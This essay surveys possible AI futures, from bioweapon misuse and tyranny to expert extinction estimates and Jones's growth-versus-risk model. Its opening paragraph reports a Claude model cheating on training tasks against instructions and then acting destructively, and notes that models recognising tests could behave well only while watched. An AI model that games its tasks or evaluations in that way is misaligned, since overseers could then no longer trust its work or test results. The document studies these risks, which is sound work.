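In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude cheated on training tasks although its instructions forbade it. In Amodei's account, Claude decided that it must be a bad person, and then became destructive in other ways. The problem disappeared when the researchers told Claude that it could cheat. The experiment used real training environments, so critics can't dismiss it as an artificial trap. It also shows that developers can fix such a flaw once they find it. Finding it may be difficult, however, because a model that recognises tests could pass them by behaving well only while it is tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test.

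The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judged in February that current systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving at some of them, including working independently. Systems outside human control might keep people comfortable, ignore them, or kill them to prevent interference, so loss of control would not necessarily mean extinction.

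People could misuse AI to make weapons even if the AI had no hidden flaw. Amodei argues that few people have both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. Someone able to make a biological weapon usually has years of training and a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands usually lacks the skill. AI could give the loner that skill. As an invented example, suppose one person in ten million would release a plague if they could. The expected number of such people would be 0.005 among 50,000 trained specialists and 100 among a billion users of a sufficiently capable and unguarded AI system.

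Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The best counterargument Amodei offers is that potential attackers may not want to use biological weapons, which take months of patience, could infect the attackers too and make it hard to choose victims. He calls this flimsy protection, because a single determined group would be enough.

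An attack that killed ten million people might not be an existential catastrophe. It would kill about 0.1% of humanity, far below the 15% at which Muehlhauser would begin to worry about a lasting reversal. Amodei's example of something worse is "mirror life", bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Other living things might be unable to break them down, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life. Scientists warned in 2024 that such bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, but it is very uncertain whether anyone can make them or what they would do.

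Amodei worries even more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize power. He warns that autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI could together let a handful of people control a population without its cooperation. Several dictatorships could each control their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, without any one of them conquering the world. He considers the Chinese government the greatest danger, but also includes democratic governments and, with some awkwardness, AI companies.

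Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, finds the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. One remedy is to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would give democracies time to develop AI more carefully. It would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so readers have reason to weigh the argument without relying on Amodei's authority.

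Protecting against one of these dangers can increase another. A country that slows down to make its AI safer may fall behind a dictatorship, and a government that monitors everyone to stop terrorists gains tools it could use to tyrannize its people.

### Why the range may be wider than in the 1800s

More powerful technology increases both the good and the harm people can do. People in 1850 could not have cured most diseases, nor could they have killed everyone, even deliberately. For some peoples, industrial-age conquest was as bad as anything AI could bring, but no single event in that era threatened all societies at once.

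Society may also have less time to correct mistakes. If each major law takes as long as the EU's AI Act, legislators could pass a dozen or more one after another in a century, but only one in a decade. Even Amodei, who looks forward to the compressed century, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that its pace is probably close to the fastest society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

The largest difference is the possibility of lock-in. Past dictatorships depended on ageing leaders and on officials who could change their minds. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for over three decades, but he died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977. An AI system that enforced a ruler's wishes would not have to stop because of old age, and it could watch for anyone planning to replace it.

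It is far from certain that a dictator could use AI to hold power for a very long time. If developers can't reliably control what AI systems aim for, a dictator can't either, and his systems might stop following his wishes or act against him. Such a long tyranny would require powerful AI that is almost perfectly obedient, while loss of control would require powerful AI that disobeys. The two dangers are therefore partly alternatives, and better methods of control would make accidents rarer but tyranny easier.

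Lock-in can also tempt people with good intentions. Amodei hopes a coalition of democracies will gain a lasting advantage in AI and create an "eternal 1991", named for the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people would prefer that to permanent dictatorship, but a coalition that nobody could challenge would also be hard to correct if its own governments became oppressive.

People who expect more moderate outcomes point to slow adoption and resilience. If AI's effects take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, laws and institutions will have time to adapt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei agrees that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but says this will only delay its effects. He expects new companies to help slow, established ones adopt it or to replace them.

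Slow adoption is a better argument against rapid abundance than against catastrophe, because an attacker with a virus doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. If institutions adapt slowly while weapons spread quickly, good outcomes become less likely, but bad ones remain nearly as likely.

Resilience addresses the bad outcomes more directly. Societies can detect outbreaks early, clean indoor air, develop vaccines faster and make computer networks harder to break into. Current protections could be much stronger. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and the United States did not require such companies to screen orders. He expects defence to remain difficult in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to organise every vaccination. Resilience could still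 make many disasters recoverable, which matters a great deal on the third scale, but it offers little help against a government that controls the defences.

### A utopia that falls far short

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that avoiding catastrophe is only part of the task. He describes a "common-sense utopia" in which people are happy, free and at peace, and argues that even such a world might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

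Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), compares the search for a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is easy if the island is large and close, or if the crew can navigate well. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that the island is small, so even a very wealthy society could commit terrible wrongs. Many respectable people once saw nothing wrong with slavery, and people in a rich future might likewise fail to recognize some wrong of their own.

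Part of the argument treats the value of a future as a product of several factors. Suppose that freedom, fair distribution, the treatment of animals, the treatment of digital minds and the use of resources all matter, and that a society gets each of them 60% right. If the five contributions add up equally, the society achieves 60% of the best possible value. If they multiply, so that failure in one area spoils success in the others, it achieves 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The case that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best is therefore much stronger if the factors multiply.

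How close a future comes to the best possible one also depends on whether more good lives always make the world proportionally better. If they do, a paradise on Earth is worth almost nothing compared with one that spans thousands of solar systems. If value levels off once there are enough good lives, a paradise on Earth might be close to the best. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren or hollow, and could be today's world without any of the pain.

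MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as surviving. He thinks improving the future is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably the harder one to make progress on. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the best possible value, the expected value would be 8% of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%.

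There is no agreed measure of the best future, and people who were sure they had found it could do great harm by forcing everyone else towards it. MacAskill's argument therefore seems a better reason to keep options open than to pursue any particular utopia.

His view also implies, surprisingly, that a happy, peaceful world could be an existential catastrophe. If such a world achieved 8% of humanity's potential and could never improve, it would have permanently lost most of that potential, which meets the definition of an existential catastrophe. Anyone who finds this absurd probably believes that value levels off, or that a future can be good enough without being close to the best.

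### Two hard cases

In one possible outcome, everyone is healthy, rich and entertained, but AI systems or a small ruling group make all the important decisions and nobody can replace them. Amodei describes a version in which an AI watches each person and tells them exactly what to do and say, giving them a "good" life without freedom or pride in achievement. Such a world could come about through ordinary business and nominal consent, without a coup. Gradual disempowerment might lead to a similar result.

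This world scores highly for quality of life and for how widely people share it, but its very low score for reversibility makes it a permanent loss of control, or a tyranny if people are in charge. The classification would change if citizens had freely chosen to delegate decisions and could take them back. Even someone who cares only about happiness should prefer the reversible version, because rulers who are kind today may make a mistake or change their aims, and without reversibility their subjects would have no remedy.

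Amodei suggests that AI may make autocracy unacceptable, as the Industrial Revolution made feudalism unworkable. There is little historical support for this. Serfdom had almost disappeared in England long before the first cotton mills, and the Soviet Union industrialised rapidly under a dictatorship. Industrialisation was compatible with very different governments, and abundance from AI could be too.

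The other hard case is a world in which humans govern themselves and live free and excellent lives, served by digital minds that suffer. Digital minds are computer programs that have experiences, if such programs are possible. This world looks like utopia to every human in it, and none of the bad outcomes on the list describes it, because they all concern what happens to humans.

In his 2026 essay Amodei imagines 50 million AI geniuses, and in the earlier one he imagines AI working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If working faster meant experiencing more, 50 million such minds would experience as much in a year as 500 million to 5 billion people. Nobody knows whether faster work would mean more experience, or whether AI systems can feel anything.

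The "for whom" scale can capture this case only if it includes everyone whose welfare matters, human or not. The world would then be excellent for humans and terrible for the digital minds, and it could be far from utopia overall. The humans would be in a similar position to British families who bought cheap cotton grown by enslaved people. Humans could end the suffering, so it is reversible in principle, but they would have to give up some of their comfort, and the digital minds would have no vote.

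The opposite mistake would also be harmful. If AI systems feel nothing, restricting their use out of sympathy could delay cures for people who do suffer. Giving them votes could be worse, since anyone able to run a million copies of a program could outvote a city. There is no accepted test for whether a program has experiences, so people could make either mistake without knowing it.

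## How likely the outcomes are thought to be, and what a wide range implies

There are no past cases from which to calculate how often advanced AI leads to tyranny or abundance, so the available probabilities are people's estimates. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It surveys researchers who have published at the leading AI conferences.

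### What AI researchers expect

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 contacted. They had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the median answers: 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

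Many researchers who lean towards optimism or pessimism about AI still take the opposite extreme seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. The wide range of forecasts therefore reflects individual researchers' uncertainty as well as disagreement between them.

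AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, though the answers date from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier.

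The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median had only just reached 10%. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

The low response rate matters more, because if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the mean would fall to about 2%. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule out a milder version. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. These researchers may know more about the newest systems, and their careers and shares depend on those systems.

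### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for a version about people being unable to control AI, although extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. The difference is small for a question this speculative, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods treats the versions as giving similar results.

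Wording had a far larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they said 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so one of these answers must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the survey.

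The extinction figures are easy to misread because the question also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes permanent loss of human control. A researcher who answers 10% might therefore put the chance that everyone dies at 2%.

People who think an outcome is likely may still worry more about something else. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

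### Other groups, other numbers

Estimates depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, spent months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the resulting probability of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%, but that was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

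At the other end, people who attended a public event at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap between their estimate and that of AI researchers to the audience having chosen to come, and notes that the question had also changed slightly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports two more estimates, one from the prediction website Metaculus and one from the philosopher Toby Ord.

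| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | About 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% (median), 18% (mean) |
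| Harvard audience | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 50.5% (mean) |

Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This may explain some of the low estimates, but it doesn't show that the high ones are right, since people who study a danger closely often do so because they already feared it.

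Probability estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. IDM reports a study by MIT FutureTech in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so these results are weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

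The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel repeatedly, so it can see how individuals change their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. A belief that AI will improve slowly therefore doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, at least now.

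An earlier report on this panel shows how easily such numbers can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute first presented this as a 23% probability, then corrected the wording after a reader objected. The average would also be 23% if every panelist were certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues would choose "rapid", even though none of them would be giving that scenario a 23% chance.

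None of these surveys can distinguish a 3% chance of extinction from a 15% one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against. But even the superforecasters' estimate is about one in 260, a risk few people would accept for a bridge or an aeroplane.

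### Growth forecasts and the Dallas Fed chart

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth usually give a much narrower range. Goldman Sachs economists suggested that AI could add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade after its widespread adoption, with a median of 1.5. If income would otherwise grow by 1.9% a year, the low, median and high estimates would leave people about 3%, 16% and 34% richer after a decade than they would have been without AI, all of which would be ordinary progress. Such forecasts don't assign probabilities to extinction or explosive growth, so their narrow range isn't evidence that those outcomes are unlikely.

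In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr chart American income per head from 1870 to 2024 and extend it to 2050 under four scenarios. The first continues the past trend of about 1.9% growth a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, which makes a difference of a few thousand dollars by 2050. In the third, income rises almost vertically in a "singularity" where machines can produce everything and end scarcity, and in the fourth it falls to zero because machines have killed everyone.

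Wynne and Derr call the extreme lines hypothetical and say there is little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either, but many people shared the chart as if the Federal Reserve had forecast extinction. They consider the extra 0.3 points a more reasonable scenario, and the article states that its views are not those of the Bank. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that neither extreme line comes from a model and that such "fan fiction" doesn't belong beside 150 years of data. He is right that the lines are drawings, and putting them on the same axes as the data makes them look more precise than they are. The fall to zero is also odd, since income per person is undefined when there are no people. But without these lines, the chart would have left out the outcomes that most concern the researchers in the surveys.

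### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a model for the range between ordinary growth and a singularity. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), work consists of tasks that differ in how much computing it takes to automate them. As computing becomes cheaper, machines take over harder tasks. The scenarios differ mainly in how many very hard tasks there are:

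| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks always remain for people | Grows about 2% a year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | The same take-off, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Fast at first, then slow | Rises quickly, then more slowly | Fall, then start growing again |

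*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains these results as a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers wages by taking over tasks, while investment raises them by giving people more equipment for the tasks that remain. Wages can fall even if automation is never complete, as long as it outpaces investment. If automation slows in time, investment catches up and wages recover, much as they did in Allen's account of Engels' pause.

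At 18% a year, output doubles about every four years, but this is still below the usual threshold for explosive growth. The model's scenarios have no probabilities attached, and none includes a catastrophe. The model is useful for showing that output and wages can diverge. Averaging its four wage paths would give modest growth or decline, which matches none of them.

### Two forecasts with the same average

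The same problem affects forecasts of AI's overall effect. Suppose we score how well people fare from 0, for extinction, to 100, for the best future we can imagine, and the world today scores 50. Two forecasters both expect an average of 60:

| | Possible results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 50% chance of 55, 50% chance of 65 | 60 |
| Split forecast | 60% chance of 100, 40% chance of 0 | 60 |

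If the only choice is whether to build advanced AI, both forecasters would build it, because 60 is better than 50. Once they have other options, they should act differently.

Under the narrow forecast, a government should respond as usual, by helping people who lose their jobs and taxing those who gain. Emergency powers to stop AI would be a waste, since even the worse result is better than today. Under the split forecast, retraining schemes hardly matter, because they would be no use at 0 and easily affordable at 100. The chance of disaster matters most, since reducing it from 40% to 30% raises the average outcome from 60 to 70.

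Information is also worth much more under the split forecast. If tests could reveal which result was coming, people could go ahead in the good case and stay at 50 in the bad one, which would raise their average to 80 (60% of 100 plus 40% of 50). The same tests would be worthless under the narrow forecast, because people would go ahead whatever the tests showed.

This doesn't depend on unusual caution, because the scores already measure how well people fare. Forecasters who measure the future in income have a further problem, because losing everything hurts people much more than doubling their income helps them.

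### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. He imagines that people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. The calculation has four steps:

1. Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.
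2. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption costs 6% of consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 10%, so people should continue.
3. As they grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times consumption, the 1% risk costs as much as the growth is worth, and they should stop.
4. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

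In symbols, people should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption c. For step 4, Jones uses a standard formula for well-being,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

with ū + log c in its place when γ is 1. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much well-being as the one before, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as going from $80,000 to $160,000. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

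| γ | How long to use the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

If γ is 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth risking to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, people should stop after less than five years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss from it is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain, so people should never start, whichever value of γ is right.

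Poorer people would choose differently. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. For that person, a 2% risk is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, and the AI is still worth using. Much of the world consumes less than half the American average, so a decision that suits rich countries might not suit most people. This holds only if the poor receive their share of the growth, which Jones assumes but for which history is no guarantee.

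### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people take the whole risk when they switch the AI on. He calculates the highest chance of extinction they should accept, assuming that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and people would live to 100 on average.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
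|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk when γ is 2 because, in Jones's units, an average American life today scores 6 per year and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Risking 6 to gain 1 makes sense only if the chance of losing is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

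If γ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. Choosing values above 1 is reasonable, though he is partly choosing them because he prefers the conclusion they lead to.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than infinite wealth does. When γ is 2, doubling lifespans raises it from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does, and they can be compared directly with what people would lose by dying. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. Amodei hopes for lifespans of 150 years, a smaller gain than Jones assumes, so the acceptable risk would be lower than 29% if that hope came true.

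### Objections to the model

Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". This seriously weakens the first calculation, where the difference between them determines whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all. The single-gamble calculation works out a threshold instead of assuming a risk, but someone still has to compare that threshold with a real probability.

The surveys don't settle whether the risk is worth taking. In Jones's model with γ at 2 or 3, the AI researchers' median of 10% and mean of 18% are too high to justify the risk if AI brings only wealth, but low enough if it also doubles lifespans. The superforecasters' 0.38% is low enough in every case. The researchers' figures also include outcomes in which people survive without power, but Jones's model leaves out both those outcomes and tyranny. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that scenarios with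 the same chance of extinction can have very different effects on growth, so a single probability isn't enough to decide.

Another objection to Jones's model is that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces the same risk either way, but many people think extinction is far worse because it also prevents every later generation. Jones acknowledges this and says it could justify accepting less risk.

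Giving the future more weight in the model can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because more is at stake. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Births continue at the same rate, so longer lives mean a larger population in every future century, and the model adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. In Jones's simpler version, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the total amount of life and would be worth a 50% chance of losing everything.

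Few people who care about future generations would accept that bet, partly because generations that are never born gain nothing from the longer lives of others. The result is better evidence that this way of adding up well-being has a problem than that the gamble is worth taking.

### The value of delay

The most practical objection is that people can wait. Jones mentions that safety research might reduce the risk, and that it may then be best to delay using AI until the risk stops falling. His single gamble can be extended to show what waiting is worth. Suppose that γ is 2, and that AI would bring infinite consumption but no longer lives. Using it today carries a 10% chance of extinction, and five years of research might cut that to 4%. If we set the value of never using AI at 100, the choices compare as follows:

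| Choice | Expected well-being |
|---|---|
| Never use AI | 100 |
| Use it now, at 10% risk | 96.9 |
| Wait five years, then use it at 4% risk | 102.4 |
| Wait five years, then use it although the risk is still 10% | 96.6 |

Waiting turns a bad gamble into a good one because, if the research fails, people can still decide not to use AI and get 100. Wasting five years loses little value (96.6 instead of 96.9), since most of the value lies in the long future and people live well in the meantime.

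Delay does more harm if AI would save lives. In Jones's example, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so each year of waiting means one more death for every 200 people. A year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by roughly half a percentage point. A five-year delay would easily be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 10% to 4%, but not if nobody learned anything in that time.

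In an extension of the model, Tom Houlden asks how long the best pause would be. He published a table of optimal pauses, then reported in August 2025 that, because of an error in his code, it had produced pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not necessarily the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases where it was not in the original ones. Precise answers from such models can be unreliable even when the reasoning behind them is sound.

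All these calculations assume that one decision-maker acts for everybody, which is far from how the pace of AI is set. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg column, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for slower development and outside evaluators. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. His objection is to one country waiting alone. If a rival went ahead with an equally dangerous system, Americans would still bear the risk and would lose the time they had hoped to use.

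In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were evenly divided about the pace they wanted over the next five years, with 34% preferring faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. A larger share, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety.
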